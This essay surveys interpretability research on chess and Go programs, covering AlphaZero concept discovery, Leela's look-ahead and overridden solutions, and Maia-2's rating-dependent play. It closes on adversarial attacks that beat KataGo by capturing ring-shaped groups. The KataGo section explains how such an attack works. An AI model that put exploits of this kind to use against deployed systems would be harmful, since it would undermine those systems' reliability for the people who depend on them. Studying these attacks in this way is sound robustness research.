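Probes for human concepts can find only concepts that people have already named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were new to people, and then tried to teach those concepts to grandmasters.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, and knowledge as useful information. Information is useful if someone can use it to solve a task. For instance, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can use it to pick out beaks on birds. "Unit" means the concept contains nothing irrelevant. This definition of knowledge is narrower than the causal-influence definition because it excludes Queen Victoria's mutation, which had large effects but was no use to anyone.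 It doesn't require belief or require the information to keep itself in existence.

The researchers assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, given by a vector $v$. To find these directions, they used AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search considers many lines of play, chooses one and rejects the others. If a concept explains the choice, they reasoned, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along a rejected one. They therefore looked for the vector that solves

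$$\min_v \sum_i |v_i| \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations $t$ moves into the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising the sum favours vectors that use few activations. (A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so in practice something has to rule it out, such as a minimum gap between the two sides.)

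Suppose a network had only two activations. After one move they are 3 and 1 in the chosen line, and 1 and 1 in the rejected one. After two moves they are 4 and 1 in the chosen line, and 2 and 2 in the rejected one. If we require a gap of at least 1, the solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$. The first activation is enough to separate the lines, so the method ignores the second. AlphaZero had 16,384 activations, and the researchers added more rejected lines that branched off later, so that a vector was less likely to fit by accident. They left out pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They also reversed the inequality to look for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

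To make it more likely that they would find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They also chose layers in which the activations from AlphaZero's own games seemed to contain more than those from human games. In the nineteenth layer, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those from grandmasters' games in 7,857. At the input, the human games varied in slightly more directions, so the difference was not due to AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

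The method produces many vectors, some of which fit only a single position, so the researchers tested whether another network could learn from each concept. For each vector, they found other positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities held. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing the latest one that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others.

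The article reports that 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts dropped out because of how the student was chosen, rather than because students tried and failed to learn them. In the results it shows, students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they played such positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably not specific to the concept.

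For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining concept vector, first from directions common in AlphaZero's games and then from directions common in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a more accurate result no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test and about 17 would pass both.

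This filter is reasonable, but it measures novelty relative to AlphaZero's representations of human games. A grandmaster may well understand an idea that rarely comes up in games or that opponents rarely allow.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also amplified concept vectors inside the network, which changed its moves. This is evidence that the network uses the concepts as well as tracking them.

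### Four grandmasters before and after

One of the concepts came up in an opening position where a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero instead put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In the main line, White then gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White is better after this exchange only because Black's pawn has moved, and would otherwise be lost.

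The study's participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. The preprint names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each of them worked on three or four concepts, with no labels or explanations. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and afterwards they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The journal version gives the scores without names:

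| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. All four improved, though one of them by only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to chance. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but the uncertainty appears larger from the counts. With eight concepts up, two down and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts can't be less than about 0.3. The gain may still be real, but if studying had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at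 least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

The article also describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although they think experienced players are less susceptible to this. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in positions unrelated to the concepts. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks, but it would have been harder with world champions, who had little time. Without this comparison, the study shows that top players got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions of this sort, but not whether they learned the particular concepts. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed.

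A smaller problem is that Kramnik had already analysed AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four participants was familiar with its style.

### Is teaching a fair test of knowledge?

Aristotle thought that being able to teach was a sign of knowledge, because people who know why something works can teach it, while those with only experience can't. AlphaZero doesn't meet this standard, because the researchers chose the positions and AlphaZero supplied only the lines of play. The grandmasters had to work out what the puzzles had in common, and Schut and colleagues concede that this is not obvious even for the two examples they discuss at length.

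People can learn from examples without explanations. An apprentice can learn to judge when dough is ready by watching a baker who could never describe the signs. If the grandmasters did learn something from AlphaZero's lines, that is good evidence that the network contains information that works in new positions, and it counts against the idea that AlphaZero merely remembers its training games.

Failing to teach someone is much weaker evidence about the teacher's knowledge than succeeding. The failure of Ryle's stupid chess pupil doesn't show that his teacher knew nothing. Similarly, some laboratories couldn't build Collins's laser from written instructions, even though other laboratories could build it. The preprint raises the possibility that some of AlphaZero's concepts are too hard for people to learn. If so, a failure to learn them reflects human limits, and the network has the same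 information either way. Copying AlphaZero's file to another computer takes a few seconds and transfers even the skills that no person can learn from it.

How much people can learn from an endgame table depends heavily on the learner. Some of the winning lines in these tables last for hundreds of moves, and grandmasters can see no plan in them. Yet in 1992 the English grandmaster John Nunn published a book of advice about rook endings that he had worked out from a table, by finding rules in it that were short enough to learn.

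The test can also be too easy to pass. In both the network experiment and the human one, success meant choosing the same move as AlphaZero. If AlphaZero had a bad habit, a student could score higher by learning it. AlphaZero's moves are usually good, but we know this from its results against other programs, not from these experiments. A better test of a concept's usefulness would be whether students who learn it win more games.

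Teaching a pupil what a network has learned is a reasonable way to find some of the network's knowledge, if other evidence shows that the lessons are correct. But it doesn't reliably show that the rest of the network contains no knowledge, because the pupil may be too weak to learn some of what AlphaZero knows.

### Do the weights keep themselves in existence?

AlphaZero's weights easily satisfy the causal-influence definition, because different weights would lead to different moves. The persistence definition is harder to apply, because the weights have lasted for different reasons at different times.

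AlphaZero's training is a loop in which the network's weights affect its moves in self-play, those games become training data, and the data changes the weights. If the network tends to keep its king sheltered and this helps it win, the search will mostly pick the same moves as the network, and training will preserve or strengthen the tendency. A tendency to give away bishops for nothing loses games, so training removes it. The loop is real even though it depends on the training procedure, since a gene also needs help to be copied.

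A better objection is that some patterns would appear in the finished network whether or not they had been there earlier. In every training run that McGrath and colleagues examined for piece values, the network arrived at roughly the same ones. If someone had deleted this information halfway through, further training would probably have restored it. In that case, the rules of chess and the training procedure explain why the finished network contains the information, and its earlier presence explains little. Genes are different, since a species that loses a gene rarely gets it back.

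The clearest case of a self-sustaining pattern in AlphaZero is a preference that may not improve its play. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two good replies on the third move, which many experts consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. In two runs, the finished network gave a probability of about 90 per cent to the Berlin defence, a knight move. In the other two, it gave the Berlin less than 8 per cent and the other reply, a pawn move, more than 85 per cent.

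The training procedure suggests how a network could come to favour one of two equally good moves. The search runs more simulations on moves the network already gives a high probability, and training then shifts each move's probability towards its share of the simulations. Game results don't correct an early preference between equally good moves, so the preference can reinforce itself. On this explanation, a network that prefers the Berlin does so largely because it already did earlier in training. That preference fits the persistence definition better than the value of a queen does, even though the queen's value is far more useful to know.

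After training, playing games no longer changes AlphaZero's weights, which survive because people store and copy the files. The weights could still count as knowledge if people copy them for their content, as cooks copy a good recipe for its instructions. One test is whether people would have kept the file if the weights had been shuffled.

Some saved copies of AlphaZero exist regardless of what they contain. McGrath and colleagues could study the network after 16,000 training steps because somebody had set up the training system to save a copy every 1,000 steps, whether it played well or badly. But DeepMind is unlikely to have kept and studied a finished network that played at random. The information in the finished network therefore helped cause its own survival, in part by influencing people's choices.

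Leela Chess Zero is a stronger example than AlphaZero. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights, and the program no longer competes, so whether its files are kept now depends on the interest of a few researchers. Leela's developers rebuilt the system from DeepMind's published description and release their networks for free. People mostly download the strong ones, and Leela still competes at the highest level.

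People copy a network as a whole, so when they copy one because it wins games, they also copy any patterns in it that hurt its play. The copying may be a reason to say that the finished network contains knowledge, but it doesn't show that any particular pattern in it is knowledge. For that we would have to know whether the pattern contributes to the winning, which we could test by changing the pattern and seeing whether the network plays worse.

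Human players may also have adopted some of AlphaZero's ideas. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described many of them in their 2019 book *Game Changer*, including its habit of advancing the pawn at the edge of the board towards the enemy king. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said that AlphaZero had influenced his play. Schut and colleagues treat it as an open question whether players adopted its ideas more widely. This would be difficult to settle because players were studying with other strong programs at the same time.

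When players adopted an idea from AlphaZero, they reconstructed it from the games, as people reconstruct any idea from what others say and do, and copied no numbers out of the network. A player who tries the pawn march and wins will probably try it again, and opponents who lose to it may take it up themselves. If they find a good answer, the idea will become less popular. The idea is therefore information that persists because of its effects, under constant criticism from people who want to beat it. It persists in the minds and books of chess players and would survive there if DeepMind deleted every copy of AlphaZero, but its popularity does little to preserve the weights.

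## Leela and Maia-2: chess knowledge that does not reach the move

Leela's weights are public, so anyone can alter the network's internal activity and see how its play changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) used this method to test whether the policy network works out future moves. The study left out the tree search, which looks ahead by design, and examined a single pass through the network. Even without search, this network has a Lichess rating above 2600. It might reach that rating purely by recognising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once.

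### One position, two turns ahead

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers and keeps a list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, a step called attention passes information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square's list separately.

In one of the puzzles, White wins by giving up a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 before it selects the knight move.

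The researchers tested this by patching. They made a second position that differed from the puzzle only on the square h6. They chose a change that made Leela's network much less likely to play the knight move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network, because a change that affected both might only disturb simple pattern recognition. They recorded the activations of Leela's network on the altered position, then ran it on the original puzzle, replacing the activations on one square at one layer with the recorded ones. If the knight move became less likely, the replaced activations had contained something the network needed to choose it.

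In the early layers, overwriting h6 did the most damage, as expected, since the two positions differ only there. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight lands. In the middle layers it was h4, which matters only because the rook will go there two turns later.

The same thing happened on average across about 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the right move, where a move with probability $p$ has log odds

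$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At layer 10, overwriting the square that the third move goes to lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Overwriting the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce it from 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

The researchers also found part of the route the information takes. One component in the twelfth layer often carries it from the third move's square to the first move's square. The strength of that connection is a single number among about 1.5 million in the network's attention. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did more damage than setting the component's other 4,095 connections to zero together. Other components connect squares that are, for example,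 a rook's move apart. When the researchers cut the connections that would let the network compute what a piece could do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles.

Finally, a probe could predict the third move's square with 92 per cent accuracy. So the network's activations carry information about a future move, and its choice of move depends on those activations.

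These results come from puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't, so they don't show how often Leela's network looks ahead in ordinary games. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the piece moved first has landed, usually by capturing it. The effects were weaker in the rest.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. The seventh seems to be near the limit, because a probe could predict it only poorly, though still better than from an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Overwriting a square that matters later in one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the two.

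Probes could read the opponent's moves from the activations, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. The network may track the opponent's moves without using them, or it may use them in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect. Cruz also concedes that these results could reflect elaborate pattern matching rather than planning. That possibility matters more for whether the network reasons than for whether it has and uses information about the rook's future square.

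### Right answers that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised November 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that the network gets wrong, whereas Jenner and colleagues had studied ones it gets right. They read the network layer by layer with the logit lens. To read layer 10, for instance, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and used the network's own output stage to turn what remained into move probabilities. When they played these readings against one another, playing strength rose from 351 Elo for the input alone to 1,670 for the second-to-last layer and 2,268 for the whole network.

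In many puzzles, the right move has the highest probability at some middle layer of the network but not in the final output. In one puzzle, a rook sacrifice that wins material has a probability of 88 per cent at layer 10, 61 per cent at the second-to-last layer and 12 per cent in the final output, which favours two safer rook moves. Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same criteria for hard puzzles as Jenner's team and found 8,648 puzzles in which the solution is overridden in this way, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They included an overridden puzzle only if the network would find the rest of the solution when given the first move.

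The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 87 per cent of the overridden puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Measured by Stockfish 8's handwritten evaluation terms, the later layers give more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

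To test whether this preference causes the override, the researchers steered the network by changing its activations. They calculated which change would increase the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change at layer 13. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. The researchers had worked out the direction of the change from ordinary positions and its strength from other puzzles, so they hadn't fitted either to these.

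*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network may put too much weight on defensive concerns around one of White's own pawns. This is only one position, but the explanation agrees with what the steering suggests.

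The preference for safety helps the network as well as harming it. If the network played the move that its second-to-last layer ranks highest, it would solve about 3,800 of the overridden puzzles (43.7 per cent) but fail about 5,500 of those it now solves (23.3 per cent). Giving up a rook is usually a mistake, and a network that has learned this from millions of games has learned something true. In the overridden puzzles, one piece of chess knowledge seems to prevail over another.

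The training procedure did not favour the safe move either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela's developers use to generate training targets, and it ranked the right move first in 99.4 per cent of the overridden puzzles. Puzzles like these are probably too rare in self-play for the network to have learned the exceptions.

The network's other output, the value head, estimates who will win. In 97.0 per cent of the overridden puzzles, it rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. This comparison takes two further passes through the network, each with a move already made, so it may not show that the network knows a better move than the one it plays. Before either move, the value head's average estimate is a 21.6 per cent chance of winning, 42.1 per cent of a draw and 36.3 per cent of a loss. After the right move, the estimated chance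 of winning is 75.6 per cent.

This is a bit like being unable to recall a name but recognising it immediately when somebody mentions it. Most people would say you knew the name. The comparison isn't perfect, because the position after the right move is also easier, with one fewer move to work out.

The full Leela program can use this recognition through its tree search. When it can search up to 800 positions, it plays the right move in 97.8 per cent of the overridden puzzles. So whether Leela knows the answer depends partly on whether "Leela" means the network or the program.

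### Maia-2 at a beginner's rating

Leela is meant to play the best move, while Maia-2 is meant to predict what a person of a given strength would play, including the mistakes. The user enters a position and one of 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The weights are the same for every category, but the chosen category changes how the network's attention combines information about the position.

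This makes Maia-2 useful for studying beginners' mistakes. At a low rating, the network might fail to represent what matters in the position, or it might represent it and play badly anyway. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating, switches to the best move at some higher rating and plays it at every rating above that.

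The researchers labelled positions for 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a knight is attacking two valuable pieces, or whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders. They trained a probe for each concept at each rating, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that guessing would give 50 per cent. Average accuracy was about 96 per cent and hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. Even the highest rating's probes were about 93 per cent accurate on activations from the lowest.

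Maia-2's moves did change with rating. In the positions with enough examples for the later experiments, it chose the best move only 14.4 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200, and 89.4 per cent at 1800 to 1999. The low figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the positions, so it doesn't mean that beginners generally find the best move only one time in seven.

Jiao and colleagues then tried two ways of getting better moves from the low-rating activations. First, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into move probabilities, with a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts. Second, they tried steering. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept. As a control, they amplified random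 features. The table gives the share of positions in which Maia-2 then chose the best move.

| Rating | Unchanged | Random steering | Concept steering | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses its information about these concepts, not whether it has it. If so, Maia-2 reproduces beginners' moves without reproducing their ignorance, since a beginner who loses a queen has often not noticed the threat. The researchers point out that this matters for teaching software that uses simulated pupils. A simulated pupil can make the same mistakes as a real pupil and still be a poor model of what the real pupil knows.

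### Does the measuring tool supply the knowledge?

In Plato's *Meno*, an enslaved boy who has never studied geometry works out how to double the area of a square by answering Socrates' questions. Socrates concludes that the boy already had the answer in him. Many readers have replied that the questions more or less gave it to him. One can object to probes and retrained output layers in the same way, because researchers train them with the right answers.

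As a control, Jenner's team also trained their probe on an untrained copy of Leela's network. It reached only 15 per cent accuracy there, compared with 92 per cent on the trained network, so most of the probe's accuracy must come from what the network learned in training rather than from the probe itself.

The main results for Maia-2 don't include a comparison with an untrained network. One would be useful because the 172 concepts depend only on the current position, and even an untrained network passes on some information about where the pieces are. The comparison between ratings is safer, since the probe should contribute about equally at each one. But the stability across ratings is less surprising than it looks, because Maia-2 first processes the board without receiving the rating, and its later layers add to that result instead of replacing it. If the early stage detects that a knight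 is under attack, that information will probably still be there at the end, whatever the rating. The stability is therefore partly a consequence of Maia-2's design, though the information is still present.

The retrained output layers are more doubtful. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each one on positions in which the best move deals with one particular concept, and 128 of the 172 concepts are about a piece on one particular square. One concept, for example, is that the opponent has a poorly defended piece on e5. In all the positions for that concept, the best move deals with that piece, and it will often capture it. An output layer could score well by learning to favour captures on e5, while using very little information from the activations. In that case the knowledge would have come from the people who chose the positions.

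Two controls partly address this. When the researchers tested each new output layer on the other concepts' positions, it did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings, so the new layers don't simply play better in general. But a layer that had only learned to favour captures on e5 would also do badly on those positions. The researchers also trained output layers on activations from the highest rating alone, and these still chose the best move 80.0 per cent of the time at ratings below 1200. This is good evidence that the layers don't depend on corrections learned specifically for low ratings. It doesn't exclude the shortcut, though, because favouring captures on e5 would work equally well at every rating. One way to test for the shortcut would be to shuffle the activations among the positions for a single concept and retrain. If accuracy stayed high, the activations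 would have contributed little.

Steering is less vulnerable to this objection because it multiplies features that are already active and has no effect on a feature at zero. But the researchers chose which concept to amplify in each position and adjusted the strength for each concept and rating. A beginner who saves their queen after being told to look at it has found the move, but with help. Similar help may account for part of the rise from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent.

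The logit lens involves no training, so it can't learn the answers, but it counts a solution as found if the move ranks first at any layer before the end. Most of the solutions are captures, and the early layers tend to favour captures. In one of the overridden puzzles, the winning queen capture already has a probability of 63 per cent after the first layer, when the network has hardly begun to process the position. A layer that favours this move because it is a capture is right by luck, a little like Smith with his ten coins.

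Sandmann and colleagues tested how many of the solutions depended on look-ahead. They used 2,068 overridden puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they cut the single connection that Jenner's team had found, the right move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. Cutting all the component's other connections had this effect in only 9.8 per cent. When they also cut a second, similar connection, the figure rose to 44.4 per cent, against 7.5 per cent for a comparable control. The share that depended on look-ahead could be higher, because the information may also travel by other routes. The network probably worked out many of the overridden solutions by looking ahead, but these results don't show that it worked out all 8,648 that way.

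Their steering result also has a caveat. With the same steering, the network solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had been solving. The gains included 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, which is nearly half of the 519. In those puzzles, the steering can't have uncovered a solution that a later layer had overridden. It may have helped simply because puzzles reward aggressive play. That could also explain some of the 71.7 per cent, although in those puzzles at least one layer had ranked the right move first.

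### Knowing an answer and giving another

People often know one thing and say or do another. A chess teacher playing against a seven-year-old sees that she can win the child's queen but moves a pawn instead. She still knows the better move, since she could name it if asked and would play it against a stronger opponent.

Like the teacher, Maia-2 can play the best move in a position where it plays a worse one at a low rating. Given a higher rating, it plays the best move with the same weights, which shows without any probe or retraining that the weights contain what it needs. But the teacher has the winning move in mind when she decides against it, and the experiments don't show that Maia-2 has worked out the best move at the low rating. The probes show that its activations contain information about threats, but a player can know that her queen is under attack without knowing where to move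 it. Jiao and colleagues also say they haven't shown that weaker outputs in language models come from deliberate concealment.

Leela's network is closer to an exam candidate who writes down the right answer, loses confidence and replaces it with one that looks safer. Whether he knew the answer depends on how he got it. We may well say that he knew it and should have trusted himself if he worked it out properly, but not if it was one of five possibilities he had scribbled down. The experiment that cuts the look-ahead connection is a way of telling which of these cases the network resembles.

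The candidate, though, really did believe his first answer for a moment. A middle layer of Leela's network is one stage in a calculation that normally runs to the end, and it ranks moves only when a researcher connects it to the output stage. If we judge belief by behaviour, as people do with Walter and his burnt house, the network's belief is most plausibly the move it finally ranks highest. On the traditional definition, then, the network doesn't know a solution that later layers override, because it doesn't believe that solution.

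### Influence on what?

The causal-influence definition doesn't require belief, and an overridden solution still has effects. In one puzzle, Leela's network assigns a probability of only 5.8 per cent to the right move, which leads to checkmate. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the look-ahead connection, the probability fell to 1.0 per cent. The information therefore affects the output, but too weakly to change which move ranks first.

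In the full program, even a low probability matters, because the search spends more time on moves to which the network gives a higher probability. The override delays the search in finding the solution but rarely prevents it. With a budget of eight positions, Leela found 53.7 per cent of the overridden solutions, and 75.3 per cent when the researchers substituted the probabilities from the second-to-last layer. With a budget of 800 positions, there was hardly any difference.

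Whether this information has causal influence depends on which of Leela's outputs we consider. It affects the network's probabilities but not its top-ranked move, and it probably affects the move the full program plays after a decent search. Asking whether information affects the move seemed enough for Stockfish, but for Leela we also have to specify whether the network or the full program chooses that move.

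Influence on later layers is too weak a standard, because almost any change to a network's activations will change something in later layers. The "latent thoughts" in Kshirsagar's chess model would meet this standard, even though the model showed no sign of using the information in them.

Influence on the output is the sensible standard for knowledge for anyone who has to rely on the program. A middle layer favoured the sacrifice, but that doesn't help a player who asks Leela's bare network for a move and gets the safe rook move.

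Jiao and colleagues conclude that, for AI systems in general, a test under one set of conditions can understate what a system could do under another. To learn what a system might do in other circumstances, it makes sense to ask which information is recoverable, meaning that it would affect the output after some specified change to the system. Recoverable information differs from information that is merely stored, which can be extracted but may have no effect, and from information that the system already uses.

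Some ways of recovering information from a network require much more than others. Changing the rating given to Maia-2 is enough to get the best move. Steering takes a good deal of work and someone who knows which features to amplify. Retraining an output layer takes thousands of solved examples, and enough of them could teach many networks things they had never contained. Successful retraining therefore doesn't show that a network already had the knowledge, just as a child's ability to learn French doesn't show that the child already knows it. Anyone who claims that a network has recoverable knowledge should say what change recovers it and check that the same change doesn't work equally well on a network that never had the information.

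## KataGo: superhuman play with a basic gap

Leela's network sometimes finds a good move but plays another. KataGo, the strongest freely available program for the board game Go, has a different gap. It beats the best human players but misjudges whether an opponent can capture certain large groups of stones, something amateurs easily learn to judge.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are called its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying all its liberties (*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, 2025). A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and a group of two has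 six.

A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a closed ring, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside it. The capture rule applies to rings too, so if the opponent fills every liberty, inside and outside, the whole ring comes off the board, which often decides the game.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and combines a network with a tree search. Go programmers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than any human.

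Researchers trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It first won on a technicality, by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules that Go programs use. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, then trained a new attacker.

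The new attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones with a circle of connected stones, then captures the circle by surrounding it from outside. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022 playing at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. It won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Even 58 per cent would be remarkable, because the attacker loses to amateurs.

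Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and even won after giving it a head start of nine stones. For comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had a head start of two stones when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin planned to avoid fights and secure territory, and Korean commentators had thought that even one win would be a success.

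The gap isn't peculiar to one network. People have beaten several other strong Go programs with rings, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

### Repairs that fixed only the old attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 of its games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

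In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first was this same training, which KataGo's developers had continued and extended. The second was to train an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was to train a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. The layers of a convolutional network mostly combine information from neighbouring points, while a transformer's attention can connect distant points directly.

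New attackers captured rings from all three:

| Program attacked | KataGo's or defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the repairs. Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but the new attackers won with rings that differed in size, position or the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these differences subtle and the new rings about as easy to defend against as the old ones.

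The repairs did make the attack harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the nine-round defender, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolution with attention reduced what the paper calls the attack probability from about 70 to 24 per cent on 24 games from Wang's team.

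It is unclear whether the gap is still open in late 2026. KataGo now has a transformer network, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says to expect "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but doesn't mention rings. In an August 2026 livestream, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by playing like a fool, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 三言财经. Ke described messy play that wears the program down and works even after giving it nine stones. That sounds like the ring attack, but the article doesn't name the shape or say which version of any program he meant. Someone would have to train a new attacker against the current network to find out whether the gap remains.

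### Counting the same liberties twice

KataGo's main developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a 2023 comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may estimate a large group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for most shapes, but in a ring the totals keep circling, so the network counts the same liberties two or three times.

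A simplified version shows the problem. Suppose that at each step $t$ the network passes a number from each stone $u$ to each neighbouring stone $v$ in the group:

$$m_t(u\to v)=\ell(u)+\sum_{w\neq v}m_{t-1}(w\to u)$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the number of liberties next to $u$, the sum covers $u$'s other neighbours in the group, and all the numbers start at zero. A stone's estimate is its own liberties plus the numbers it receives. If no two stones share a liberty, the estimates in a straight line of stones soon reach the right total and stay there. In a ring of 20 stones with five liberties, each liberty is counted from both directions, and counted again on every trip around the ring. A stone with no liberties of its own has an estimate of 10 after 20 steps and 20 after 40, so a ring that the opponent is about to capture would look safe.

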